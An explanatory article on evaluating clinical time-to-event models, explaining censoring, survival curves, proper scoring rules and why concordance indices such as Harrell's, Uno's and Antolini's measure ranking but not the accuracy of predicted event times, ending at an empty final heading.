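# Concordance scores and the accuracy of predicted event times in clinical models

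## Event times, incomplete follow-up and three ways a prediction can be right

Time-to-event prediction estimates how long it will be from a stated starting point until a stated event, such as a stroke or death. The statistical methods are called survival analysis because the event was so often death, but they also apply to relapses and machine failures. Researchers who build these predictions for patients usually grade them with the concordance index, or C-index, which is the share of comparable patient pairs that a model puts in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect order. Because the C-index measures only ranking, a high score doesn't establish that a model can accurately predict when a patient will have the event.

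### From a discharge date to an event time

Take a man of 64 who leaves hospital on 1 March after treatment for chest pain. His doctor would like to know when, if ever, he will have a heart attack. The discharge date is the starting point, or index date. The event time $E$ is the number of days from then until the heart attack. The censoring time $C$ is the number of days until the hospital loses sight of him, perhaps because he moves to another city or because the study closes. The data contain only whichever comes sooner, so he contributes two numbers, an observed time and an event indicator:

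$$T = \min(E, C), \qquad \Delta = \mathbb{1}[E \le C].$$

If he has the heart attack on day 200 and the hospital is still following him, then $T = 200$ and $\Delta = 1$. If he moves away on day 120, then $T = 120$ and $\Delta = 0$, and we know only that $E$ is more than 120. Statisticians call this censoring, or more precisely right-censoring, because the missing part lies to the right on the time line.

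Whether a patient is censored depends on the event being studied. Zabor, Pennell and Patil (2026), in *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies*, give the example of a patient who dies with no documented recurrence of cancer. This patient has an event in an analysis of death but is censored in an analysis of recurrence. They also insist that every patient must be free of the event, and at risk of it, on the index date.

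Censored times usually make up a substantial share of the data. In *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate survival models, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite a 23-year prostate cancer study in which roughly 68 to 80% of the men had censored times because they did not die of the disease.

### The survival curve and what it yields

A single date would be a rash answer to the doctor's question. A fuller one is a survival curve, the probability of still being event-free at each future time:

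$$S(t \mid x) = \Pr(E > t \mid X = x),$$

where $x$ stands for whatever the model has to go on about this patient at the index date. The curve starts at 1 and can only fall. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, read one off for people with stage-4 stomach cancer: a 95% chance of living at least 2 months, 50% for 11 months, 5% for 51 months. That curve describes the whole group. A model that used age, blood tests and other details gave two of these patients very different curves, which crossed 50% at 20.2 months and at 2.6 months. Both died close to those times, although two hand-picked patients are an illustration and not a test.

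A second way to describe the same thing is the hazard, the rate at which the event strikes at time $t$ among people who have reached $t$ without it:

$$h(t) = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}.$$

The survival curve and the hazard can each be calculated from the other, as Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers. The hazard shows more clearly how the risk changes over time. About a third of their 825 women with ovarian cancer died in the first year, when the hazard was high, and the hazard declined afterwards.

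Suppose the man's hazard is a constant 0.02 per month. This figure is made up, and a constant hazard is simpler than the pattern in real heart patients. His survival curve is then $S(t) = e^{-0.02t}$, from which we can calculate several quantities.

- The probability of a heart attack by a horizon $t^*$, meaning a fixed time after the prediction, is $1 - S(t^*)$. For one year it is about 21%.
- The median event time is the first time at which the curve reaches one half, $\inf\{t : S(t) \le 0.5\}$. Here it is about 35 months.
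- The restricted mean time is the area under the curve up to a limit, $\int_0^{t^*} S(t)\,dt$, which is the average event-free time within that limit. With a limit of 24 months it is about 19 months.

If the limit is removed, the result is the ordinary mean, which is 50 months. So 19, 35 and 50 months are all correct answers about the same man from the same curve. Analysts rarely use the ordinary mean, partly because a few very late events pull it upwards and partly because it depends on the far end of the curve, where hardly anyone remains under observation. The median may not exist. Haider and colleagues show a predicted curve that stops at 83 months with the patient's survival probability still at 65%, so finding a median requires an assumption about the curve after that point.

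### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Nobody observes a survival curve directly. For a group of patients, the standard way to estimate one from partly censored data is the Kaplan-Meier method. It cuts follow-up at each time an event occurs, works out the fraction of those still under observation who get past that point, and multiplies the fractions together. If $d_j$ patients have the event at time $t_j$, and $n_j$ were event-free and under observation just before it, then

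$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

The tutorial *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)* works through ten patients over 36 months:

| Interval (months) | At risk | Events | Censored | Fraction who get past | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 19–25 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.77 |
| 25–36 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.62 |

Three patients had the event, four were censored because their follow-up ended early, and three remained event-free. Excluding the censored patients gives a survival estimate of 3 out of 6, or 50%, while counting them as survivors gives 7 out of 10, or 70%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate falls between the two because it includes each censored patient in the denominator only until their follow-up ends. This works only if the patients who leave have the same outlook as those who stay, which isn't true when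 patients stop coming to clinic because they are too ill.

A lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an example shows the value of analysing when events happen. In the trial, 81% of the patients on radiotherapy alone relapsed, compared with 69% of those who also had chemotherapy. These percentages don't measure how long the remissions lasted. On the Kaplan-Meier curves, the median time without relapse was 232 days for radiotherapy alone and 402 days for the combination.

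### Why ordinary regression error fails

Predicting an event time resembles regression, the prediction of a number, which is naturally scored by the average gap between predicted and true values. That average can't be calculated when some patients are censored, meaning their follow-up ends before the event, because their true event times are unknown. Suppose a man is still well when his follow-up ends at 12 months. If a model predicted a heart attack at 8 months, it was wrong by at least 4 months. If it predicted 30 months, it could be exactly right or wrong by a decade.

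Leaving out the censored patients makes it possible to calculate the average error in predicted times, but the result is misleading. Suppose a large group of men all have the same heart attack hazard of 0.02 per month, in a study that closes after 24 months. About 38% of them have a heart attack in that time, on average 11 months after discharge. For those men alone, the correct median for the whole group, 35 months, is off by about 24 months on average. A prediction of 11 months for everybody is off by only about 6, so it scores much better even though it describes the whole group less well. Treating the censoring date as the event date is no better, since every such date is too early. There are measures of time error for censored data, but each requires some assumption about what happened after follow-up stopped.

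### Order, probability and time

A prediction about event times can be right in three senses, and each has its own family of measures.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event earlier ahead of those who have it later or not at all. Measuring it requires only a risk score, a number that orders patients from higher to lower risk and need not be a probability or a time. In an example from Lillelund and colleagues, a model predicts every event at twice its true time and still orders the patients perfectly.

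*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequencies later observed. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of surviving the next year and only 50 of them do, its probabilities are too high, however well it ranks patients by risk.

Time error is the gap between the predicted and actual event times in days, months or years, and is usually summarised as a mean absolute error. If a model predicts a heart attack in month 34 and it happens in month 10, the prediction is out by two years.

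Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the others. *Evaluating Survival Models*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-survival, notes that the C-index ignores the actual values of the risk scores, so it cannot measure calibration. Conversely, a model that predicts something close to the population average for every patient may have a respectable mean absolute error even though its ranking is close to random.

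The difference between calibration and time error is easier to miss. Suppose the model gives the man with the constant hazard his exact true curve, so that no better probabilities are possible. Its best single guess is still the median of 35 months, and that guess will miss the time of his heart attack by an average of 35 months because the timing is so unpredictable. Haider and colleagues make the general point that a meaningful distribution should not be expected to give a time error of zero. A large error may therefore come from a poor model or from a disease with unpredictable timing, and the size of the error is not enough to tell which.

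### Proper scoring rules

Any score creates an incentive for whoever is trying to do well on it. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Write $L(F, E)$ for the loss when the forecast is the distribution $F$ and the event happens at time $E$, with lower values better. The rule is proper if, whatever the true distribution $P$,

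$$\mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\big[L(P, E)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\big[L(F, E)\big] \quad \text{for every forecast } F,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}$ means the average over event times drawn from $P$. It is strictly proper if only the true distribution reaches that minimum. The distinction has some bite: *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) offers the example of a loss that equals 42 for every forecast, which is technically proper and completely useless.

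If a patient's true chance of a heart attack within a year is 30% and a forecaster predicts probability $q$, the expected squared error is $0.3(1-q)^2 + 0.7q^2$. This is smallest at $q = 0.3$, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. The expected absolute error is $0.3(1-q) + 0.7q$, which is smallest at $q = 0$, so the forecaster does best by reporting that a heart attack is impossible. The Brier score uses squared error at a chosen time horizon, averaging the squared difference between predicted survival probability and actual status.

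Censoring is also a problem here, because $L(F, E)$ requires $E$, which may be missing. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) address this by censoring the forecast in the same way as the data before comparing the two. Their guarantee holds only within the follow-up period, because no score can distinguish a good forecast from a bad one at times when no patient could still be under observation.

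### Health records and clinical foundation models

Much of the data for these predictions now comes from electronic health records. The structured part of a record holds demographics, diagnoses, procedures, vital signs, laboratory results and medications, mostly as codes and numbers. The rest is free text, such as clinical notes. *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records* describes the contents as irregularly sampled, noisy and often incomplete. Entries are made when a patient comes in and staff record something. No field gives the time to a heart attack, so researchers must reconstruct the index date, the event date and the end of follow-up from entries that staff made for other purposes.

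A clinical foundation model is a large model first trained on many patients' records and then adapted to many prediction tasks. The first stage needs no hand-made labels because the training targets come from the records. In *Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data*, Mao, Prasadha and colleagues (2026) use the term only for models built for structured records. They test Med-BERT, whose second version was trained on the records and insurance claims of more than 50 million patients, and CLMBR, which was trained on the records of 2.57 million.

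Many of these models borrow their design from language models, with medical events in place of pieces of text. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how such a model can make predictions with no further training, by taking a patient's history and generating a possible continuation, event by event. If the model does this a few hundred times for the man discharged on 1 March, the share of continuations with a heart attack in the first year estimates his one-year probability of having one. Other users train a small classifier on top of the model to answer one narrow question. Mao and colleagues' two tasks were narrow in this way. Each called for a yes-or-no prediction without a date, one on whether a patient with diabetes would develop heart failure and the other on whether a patient would be diagnosed with pancreatic cancer.

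## Stating what the model is meant to predict before choosing a measure

A yes-or-no question about heart failure is easy to score, but many papers have vaguer aims. To "predict time to relapse", for example, could mean predicting the order in which patients relapse, the probability that a patient relapses by a given date, or the time at which a patient relapses. Evaluators should therefore first restate the aim as a claim that the data could show to be false, and then choose a measure that tests that claim.

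### Three testable versions of one aim

Suppose a hospital has a model for women who have just finished treatment for breast cancer. Any claim about what the model predicts has to specify the index date (the end of treatment), the event (a relapse confirmed by a scan or biopsy) and which patients it covers. The hospital could then make any of the following claims, with figures invented for the example.

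- *An order.* Of two comparable patients, the one with the higher risk score relapses first at least 75% of the time.
- *A probability by a horizon.* Of the patients who receive a predicted 20% chance of relapse within two years, about 20% do relapse within two years, and the same holds at 5% and at 50%.
- *A time with its uncertainty.* The predicted median misses the actual relapse by eight months or less on average, and half of the patients relapse inside the range that the model gives as 50% likely.

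The claim about time includes a range because even a perfect model cannot predict the exact month. For the man discharged on 1 March, the predicted median is 35 months, and the middle half of the distribution runs from 14 to 69 months. A doctor who told him only the median would leave out most of the information in the prediction.

Risk scores alone can support only the claim about order. A model that produces survival curves can support all three claims, but its developers have to test each one they make.

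### Matching the measure to the decision

The claim worth making about a model depends on how people will use its predictions. Lillelund and colleagues recommend a version of the C-index for ranking patients who are waiting for a transplant, a measure of error in predicted time for estimating how long a treatment delays an event, and calibration measures for planning supplies for a whole population, such as vaccines before an outbreak. The table extends that reasoning to some common clinical decisions.

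| Decision | Output it needs | Measure that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to see first on a ward; who gets a scarce organ | An order of patients | C-index, or a ranking measure at the horizon that matters |
| Whether to refer or treat at a set 2-year or 5-year risk of kidney failure | A probability by that horizon | Calibration at that horizon, above all near the threshold; Brier score |
| What to tell a patient who asks "how long?" | A median time and a range | Mean absolute error for the median; a calibration check on the range |
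| How many beds to keep free | The expected number of events by a date | Predicted against actual totals |

A bed planner and a ward doctor may use the same model, but the planner mainly needs to know how many patients will need intensive care, while the doctor needs to know which ones. If 200 patients each have a 3% chance of needing it tomorrow, the planner should expect to fill six beds. A model that doubled every probability would lead the planner to reserve twelve, even though its ranking of patients and its C-index would be unchanged.

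Organ allocation belongs in the first row only if the organ goes to the patient most likely to die without it, because that rule requires only a ranking by risk. If the organ goes to whoever would gain the most years, the committee needs the difference between each patient's predicted survival times with and without the transplant, which a ranking by risk cannot provide.

### A night shift that needed only a ranking

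In *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis*, Blythe, Parsons and colleagues (2024) started from a problem that junior doctors had described to them. On night shifts, these doctors look after many patients they don't know, receive constant alerts, and struggle to decide whom to visit first. The researchers fitted a Cox regression, a standard survival model that estimates how patient characteristics raise or lower the hazard, to the vital signs of adult inpatients at five Australian hospitals. The data covered 150,342 admissions and 1,016 deaths. They trained the model on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital had served as the test.

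They scored the ranking by the area under the curve (AUC). At a horizon of 24 hours, this is the probability that a patient who dies within that time ranks above one who does not. The AUC averaged 0.96 at 24 hours and was still 0.93 at one week. A logistic regression on the same vital signs, which predicted only whether a patient would die within 24 hours, reached 0.93 and 0.88 at the same horizons.

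The predicted probabilities were much less accurate. The model generally overestimated the risk of death within 24 hours, by an amount that differed between hospitals, and more than 98% of its predictions were below 1%. This mattered little for the intended use, because doctors would start at the top of the list and work down as far as they had time for that night, without applying a risk threshold. Blythe and colleagues point out that the errors would be harmful if a doctor used the scores to judge how much greater one patient's risk was than another's. They also rule out ranking for emergencies such as a rapid fall in blood oxygen, which need an alarm however ill the other patients on the ward are.

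This evaluation suits the model's purpose, but it doesn't show whether the list would help anyone. The researchers warn that the patients who died may have been those any experienced clinician would have picked out, and they regard a randomised trial as the best test of whether patients benefit.

### Kidney disease and the cost of a wrong probability

Doctors who treat chronic kidney disease often act on a patient's probability of kidney failure. KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney guidelines, gives several risk thresholds in its *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), for doctors to use alongside laboratory results and clinical judgement. It suggests referral to a specialist at a 5-year risk of 3 to 5%, multidisciplinary care above a 2-year risk of 10%, and preparation for dialysis or a transplant above a 2-year risk of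 40%.

How well a model ranks patients does not show whether its predicted risks are accurate enough to decide who should see a specialist. Suppose a risk equation doubled everyone's 5-year risk. The order of patients would not change, but someone with a true risk of 2% would appear to have a risk of 4% and would be referred to a specialist unnecessarily. *Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm* therefore aimed to validate the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, a widely used formula, in Swedish primary care and to recalibrate it if necessary.

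At the 40% threshold, errors in either direction hurt patients. Dialysis works best through a fistula or graft, a connection between blood vessels that a surgeon must create in advance. A patient who has this surgery too early goes through an unnecessary operation, while one who has it too late starts dialysis through a catheter. *Vascular Access in Older Adults Approaching Kidney Failure* cites a study from British Columbia in which the risk equation was added to referral criteria based on kidney function. The share of patients who began dialysis with a fistula or graft rose from 49% to 58%, and the share of these operations that came too early, with no dialysis in the following two years, fell from 31% to 18%. The study compared referral rules and did not isolate the effect of calibration, but it gives some idea of how a threshold can affect patients.

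Some guidelines frame the decision differently. According to *Ten tips for the management of vascular access in hemodialysis patients*, some use cut-offs in kidney function, and one approach is to refer patients 12 months before dialysis begins. A doctor who follows the 12-month rule needs to predict when dialysis will begin. Doctors planning the same operation can therefore need a probability under one guideline and a time under another, which is a good reason to write down the rule before evaluating the model.

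### Testing a claim about time

Some researchers do measure how close predicted times are to actual times. In *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, a team at Oita University Hospital in Japan predicted how long patients with kidney disease had until dialysis or another treatment that replaces kidney function. They used $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average time, and negative for anything worse. Their model reached 0.60, while the conventional method, which extrapolates the recent decline in kidney function, scored −17.1.

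That test measures the right quantity, but only among patients who had the event. All 135 had undergone dialysis, whereas a doctor making the prediction doesn't know which patients will ever need it. The model could still predict dates for many patients who would never have dialysis.

Zisser and Aran (2024), in *Transformer-based time-to-event prediction for chronic kidney disease deterioration*, worked on a far larger scale, with insurance claims from more than 130,000 people with stage 3 kidney disease. Their model, STRAFE, reads a patient's sequence of coded visits and calculates the probability of the event in each of the next 48 months. They reported a lower mean absolute error than other methods achieved in predicting the time to stage 5, the most severe stage. Their preprint, *Transformer-based Time-to-Event Prediction for Chronic Kidney Disease Deterioration* (2023), described this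 as predicting the "exact time", which is too strong. Beating other algorithms is a relative result, and the winner may still be out by many months. Lillelund and colleagues also list the study among those that calculated absolute error only for patients with an observed event. (Elsewhere in their paper they describe it as a leukaemia study that reported only a C-index. That is a mistake, and it conflicts with their own table.)

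### What 92 papers promised and what they measured

The same researchers surveyed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 to find out how often the measures used fit the papers' aims. They searched five databases, including Google Scholar, Scopus and IEEE Xplore, for combinations of survival-analysis terms and names of measures, and searched the main machine-learning conferences by hand. They included papers that used a learned predictive model and reported an empirical evaluation, and excluded purely methodological statistics and epidemiology papers without predictive modelling.

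They then judged whether each paper's measures suited its stated aims and whether the researchers had stated, justified or corrected for their assumptions about censoring. Papers that met both criteria were labelled "Yes" (26 papers), those that met one "Partially" (32), and those that met neither "No" (34). So 66 papers, or about 72%, failed at least one criterion. The rate was 73% among the 64 methods papers and 68% among the 28 applied ones, a difference equivalent to only one or two applied papers.

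Harrell's C-index, the oldest and simplest version, appeared in 62 papers (67.4%). Only nine (9.8%) used D-calibration, which tests whether events fall evenly across the predicted survival curves. Another nine (9.8%) reported a mean absolute error with some adjustment for censored patients. Most of these papers came from one research group. Lillelund or Qi was the first author of six of the nine papers that used D-calibration and eight of the nine that reported an adjusted absolute error.

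In about 42 papers, or 46% of the sample, the measures did not fully cover what the researchers had set out to do. One was the paper on MOTOR, a clinical foundation model whose developers tested its ranking and calibration but not the accuracy of its predicted times. The 72% figure is higher because it also includes about 24 "Partially" papers that had suitable measures and lost marks only over censoring.

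The labels also depend on judgement. A study of whether geographic data improve cancer survival models used Harrell's index without correcting for censoring, and got a "Yes" because it made no claims about censoring. Other studies that aimed at ranking and used the same index without the correction got a "Partially". Of the nine papers in the sample with Lillelund or Qi as first author, seven got a "Yes", compared with 19 of the other 83. Those seven labels are not independent verdicts, though they may well be deserved, since the group works on evaluation.

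The researchers acknowledge that their sample leans towards machine learning and biomedical venues and away from traditional biostatistics, so the 72% figure is also not an estimate for medical prediction as a whole. Their search terms included the names of the measures they were counting, which could have affected the percentages too. The survey is good evidence that mismatches are common in this part of the literature, but much weaker evidence of their exact frequency.

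### Five requirements for a measure

Once the claim is fixed, several measures may still be candidates. Lillelund and colleagues propose five properties, or desiderata, by which to compare them.

1. It is a proper scoring rule.
2. Practitioners can interpret it.
3. It is model-agnostic, meaning that it can be calculated from the predictions without access to the model's internal workings.
4. It is sensitive to miscalibration, so that it gets worse when the probabilities are wrong.
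5. It is robust to censoring, in the sense that its assumptions about why patients leave are plausible for the data.

None of the measures they rate has all five. Harrell's C-index is fairly easy to interpret but fails on properness, miscalibration and censoring. D-calibration detects miscalibration but is not a proper scoring rule. They consider the mean absolute error the easiest to interpret because it is expressed in days or months, but it can fail to detect badly wrong probabilities.

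Two of the ratings need qualification. The integrated Brier score gets a tick for properness, which it deserves only under a condition on censoring. To make up for patients lost to follow-up, the usual version gives extra weight to those who remain, based on one average rate of loss for everybody. Let $G(t)$ be the probability that a patient is still under observation at time $t$, and $G(t \mid x)$ the same probability for patients with characteristics $x$. If the model predicts a survival probability $a$ at time $t$ for these patients, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that the expected score is

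$$a^2 \int_0^t \frac{G(z \mid x)}{G(z)}\, f(z \mid x)\,dz \;+\; (1-a)^2\, \frac{G(t \mid x)}{G(t)}\, S(t \mid x),$$

where $f(z \mid x)$ is the density of event times, the rate at which events occur at time $z$ in the group as a whole. When every kind of patient leaves at the same rate, both ratios equal 1 and the best choice of $a$ is the true probability $S(t \mid x)$. Now take patients with a true 50% chance of surviving to the horizon, who are only half as likely as the average patient to be still under observation by then. Suppose also that their deaths all come early, before anyone has left. The expected score becomes $0.5a^2 + 0.25(1-a)^2$, which is lowest at $a = 1/3$. A forecaster who wants a good score should report 33% although the truth is 50%.

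Rindt and colleagues simulated a case in which this happens. At one horizon, a false distribution had a better Brier score than the true one (0.204 against 0.220, where lower is better). They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the weights, not to the score itself. They also prove that the log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to what the researchers observed, remains proper when the rate of loss varies with patients' recorded characteristics. Lillelund and colleagues state the condition in their text but not in their table of ratings.

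The tick for the mean absolute error is also doubtful. When all event times are known, the expected error depends only on the predicted median. For the man with the constant hazard, a forecast that he will certainly have a heart attack in month 35 has the same expected error as his true survival curve. The measure is therefore proper but not strictly proper. If the calculation leaves out censored patients, the measure is not even proper, as the example of the 24-month study showed. A claim about a time and its uncertainty needs a calibration check as well as an error in months.

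### The C-index as a default

Researchers began reporting the C-index for sensible reasons. When censoring makes ordinary regression errors unsuitable, models are often evaluated by comparing patients' relative risks instead of their absolute survival times, according to the survey *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017). The index needs only a risk score and can be explained in one sentence, which helps anyone comparing a new model with older ones.

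Lillelund and colleagues also consider a stronger defence, that the C-index is not overused. On this view, it is popular because many applications need only a good ranking, so it is often the right measure. They reply that they object only to researchers adopting the index without asking whether it fits the goal. They point to their survey, in which ranking measures appear 100 times, error measures 57 times and calibration measures 12 times, with many papers counted under more than one type.

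Those totals don't settle the matter, because ranking measures would also dominate if most applications needed ranking. The papers' stated aims are better evidence. One paper in the survey aimed to predict survival time "as close as possible" to the true time but reported only Harrell's index. Another aimed to predict the time to onset of Alzheimer's disease and also reported only that index. A need for ranking doesn't explain either choice. Still, by the survey's labels, the measures suited the aims in about 50 of the 92 papers, so the defenders are right about a large part of the literature.

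A C-index is reasonable to include in almost any evaluation, provided it isn't the only evidence for a claim about probabilities or times. Even Blythe and colleagues, whose model only had to rank patients, suggest that the AUC may be better suited to an initial check than to a full judgement of a model's quality.

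## What a concordance index measures and why it cannot show timing

The C-index counts pairs of patients and uses only the order of their predictions, so a model that predicts twice the actual time for every event still gets a perfect score. Versions of the index differ in which pairs they count, how much weight each pair gets and what they compare, but none of them measures how many months off a prediction was.

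### Counting pairs

In the hospital's model for women who have finished treatment for breast cancer, two women form a comparable pair if we know which of them relapsed first. We know this when the woman with the shorter observed time relapsed. If she was censored instead, her relapse might have come before or after the other woman's, so the pair doesn't count. A comparable pair is concordant if the woman who relapsed first had the higher risk score.

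Let $t_i$ be a patient's observed time, $\delta_i$ her event indicator and $r_i$ her risk score. Harrell's C, the original version from 1982, is the number of concordant pairs divided by the number of comparable ones:

$$\hat C_H = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} \mathbb{1}[\,t_i < t_j,\ \delta_i = 1,\ r_i > r_j\,]}{\sum_{i \ne j} \mathbb{1}[\,t_i < t_j,\ \delta_i = 1\,]}.$$

If the model predicts times instead of risk scores, a shorter predicted time $m_i$ means a higher risk, so we set $r_i = -m_i$. Take five women and two models, all invented, with times in months:

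| Woman | Observed time | Relapse seen? | Model A's predicted median | Model B's predicted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | yes | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | yes | 16 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 24 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | no (censored) | 36 | 19 |
| 5 | 20 | yes | 40 | 16 |
| **Harrell's C** | | | **1.00** | **0.89** |
| **Mean error, four observed relapses** | | | **11 months** | **2.5 months** |

Woman 1 can be compared with each of the other four, woman 2 with the three after her, and woman 3 with the last two, which makes nine comparable pairs. Women 4 and 5 can't be compared because nobody knows which of them relapsed first. Model A orders all nine pairs correctly. Model B orders eight correctly but wrongly predicts that woman 2 will relapse a month before woman 1.

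Model A has the higher C-index, but its predictions for the four observed relapses are wrong by 4, 8, 12 and 20 months, while Model B's are wrong by 2, 3, 1 and 4 months. Averaging over only the observed relapses is usually a poor way to handle censoring, but here Model B has the smaller average error no matter when woman 4, who is censored, relapses. Its total error on the observed relapses is 34 months smaller, and the two models' predictions for her differ by only 17 months.

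Her relapse date would affect the C-index more. If she relapsed at 17 months, Model A would stay at 1.00 and Model B would fall to 0.80. If she relapsed at 25 months, both models would score 0.90.

### Why stretching the predictions changes nothing

Model A predicts exactly twice the true time for each of the four observed relapses, yet its concordance score is perfect. This follows from a general rule that takes a few lines to prove.

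Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function, such as doubling, squaring or adding ten years, and replace every predicted time $m_i$ by $g(m_i)$. For any two patients,

$$m_i < m_j \iff g(m_i) < g(m_j), \qquad m_i = m_j \iff g(m_i) = g(m_j).$$

Concordant pairs therefore stay concordant, discordant pairs stay discordant, and ties stay tied, so the numerator of Harrell's C doesn't change. The denominator doesn't change either, because it doesn't depend on the predictions. This means $\hat C_H$ is the same before and after the transformation.

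Even a high C-index therefore puts no limit on the error in predicted times. Adding $k$ months to every prediction makes the mean absolute error at least $k$ minus its old value, and $k$ can be any size. Mistaking days for months would make every predicted time about 30 times too long without changing the C-index. Rossi, Sartori and colleagues (2025) make the same point about rescaling times in *Beyond Cox Models*, and *Random forests for survival data* describes the index as a function of ranks alone.

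If every predicted time were exactly right, the order would also be perfect. But predicted times can be close to the actual times and still be in a poor order, as an even simpler model shows.

### Modest error with no ranking ability

Suppose a third model predicts 10 months for every woman. It is out by 6, 2, 2 and 10 months for the four observed relapses, an average of 5, which is less than half of Model A's error. Yet it cannot rank anybody. All nine pairs are tied, and documentation from the R Project, which maintains a widely used statistical language, explains that such pairs score one half each. The C-index is therefore 0.5. (By the strict formula above, which gives ties no credit, it would be zero.)

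Small changes to these predictions can have a large effect on the C-index. If the model predicts 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4 months for women 1 to 5, its C-index is 1.00 and its average error is 4.9 months. Reversing the order of these five numbers changes each prediction by at most about 12 days, but it lowers the C-index to 0 and raises the average error only to 5.1 months.

### What the other versions change

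Researchers often want to know how well a model ranks patients over a particular period. Heagerty and Zheng proposed a version in 2005 that counts a pair only if its first event occurs before a chosen time $\tau$:

$$C_\tau = \Pr(r_i > r_j \mid E_i < E_j,\ E_i < \tau).$$

With $\tau$ at 10 months, only the relapses at 4 and 8 months can be the earlier event in a pair. Of the seven pairs that remain, Model A orders all seven correctly and Model B orders six correctly.

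The same work linked the C-index to a form of AUC for each moment. At time $t$, this AUC is the probability that a patient who has the event just then has a higher score than one who is still event-free. Monod, in *Evaluation Metrics for Survival Models*, proves that the C-index without a time limit is a weighted average of these values:

$$C = \int_0^\infty \mathrm{AUC}(t)\; 2 f(t) S(t)\, dt,$$

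where $f$ is the density of event times and $S$ the survival curve for the whole population. The total weight up to time $t$ is $1 - S(t)^2$, which reaches one half when $S(t)$ is about 0.71. Half of the C-index thus depends on the first 29% of events, because an early event forms pairs with nearly everybody else and a late one with hardly anyone. This matters when a predictor is better at some times than at others. In a study of 7,874 people that scikit-survival uses as an example, levels of certain antibody fragments in the blood ranked deaths in the near future well and later deaths less well, while age became more informative with time. Brentnall and Cuzick (2016), in *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data*, point out that when a marker loses strength in this way, the usual estimates of its C-index depend on how long the study followed people.

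Censoring also changes which pairs are available. Early events are easier to observe than late ones, so Harrell's C gives them even more influence when many patients leave. *On The C-Statistics For Evaluating Overall Adequacy Of Risk Prediction Procedures* (Uno, Cai and colleagues, 2009) proposes a version that corrects for this with censoring weights, which give remaining patients extra weight, as in the usual Brier score. It weights each pair by $1/\hat G(t_i)^2$, where $\hat G(t)$ is the estimated probability of still being under observation at time $t$ and $t_i$ is the time of the first event in the pair. The probability is squared because both patients must still be under observation at that time. If half of all patients have left by then, only a quarter of such pairs remain, and each one counts as four.

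When only a tenth of patients remain, the weight is 100, and a few late pairs can determine the result. Uno's version therefore needs a limit $\tau$ as well. In scikit-survival's simulations of 1,000 patients who left at random, Harrell's C began to overestimate performance once about 49% were censored, while Uno's stayed close to the true value on average. The weights do not help if patients leave because they are getting sicker for reasons missing from the data.

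In the example of the five women, nobody leaves before month 15, and the latest relapse that comes first in any pair is at month 12. So every weight is 1, and Uno's version gives the same scores as Harrell's. Neither the weights nor the limit $\tau$ depends on the predictions, so the proof about increasing transformations applies to both versions.

### Antolini's version and its blind spots

Many models produce a survival curve for each patient, and the curves may cross. One patient may be in more danger at first, for example just after an operation, and another later on. No single risk score describes that situation. A Cox regression avoids it by assuming proportional hazards, meaning that each patient's hazard is always the same multiple of another's, which prevents the curves from crossing. For models without this assumption, Antolini and colleagues proposed in 2005 to compare the two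 curves at the moment of the first event:

$$C_{td} = \Pr\big(S(E_i \mid x_i) < S(E_i \mid x_j) \;\big|\; E_i < E_j\big).$$

A pair of patients is concordant if the model gave the one who has the event first a lower chance than the other of still being event-free at that time. $C_{td}$ is not a test of timing, even though it uses whole curves and real event times, because there are two kinds of timing error it does not detect.

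The first is an error that affects everyone's probabilities in the same way. If a model outputs $h_t(S(t \mid x))$ instead of $S(t \mid x)$ as each patient's survival probability at each time $t$, where $h_t$ is an increasing function that is the same for all patients, $C_{td}$ doesn't change, because the formula only compares two patients' probabilities at the same $t$. For example, raising every survival probability to the fourth power multiplies all the hazards by four but leaves $C_{td}$ unchanged. Two women with predicted relapse risks of 10% and 20% at one year would then have predicted risks of 34% and 59%, and if their hazards are constant, their predicted median times would shrink to a quarter of their original values.

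Stretching the time scale can also leave the score unchanged. Suppose a model predicts that every event will take twice as long as it should, so that its curves are $\tilde S(t \mid x) = S(t/2 \mid x)$. For a relapse at month 12, the formula now compares the two original curves at month 6. If the curves never cross, the same woman has the lower curve at both times, and the pair is scored as before. If Model A gave each woman a constant hazard that matched her predicted median, its curves would not cross, and it would get a perfect score on Antolini's version too.

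When curves cross, stretching them can change the score. If two curves cross at month 10, their order at month 6 is the reverse of their order at month 12, so stretching them can turn a concordant pair into a discordant one. $C_{td}$ is therefore slightly more sensitive to timing than Harrell's C, but only through changes in ranking. It still doesn't measure the size of an error in months.

### Risk by a fixed horizon

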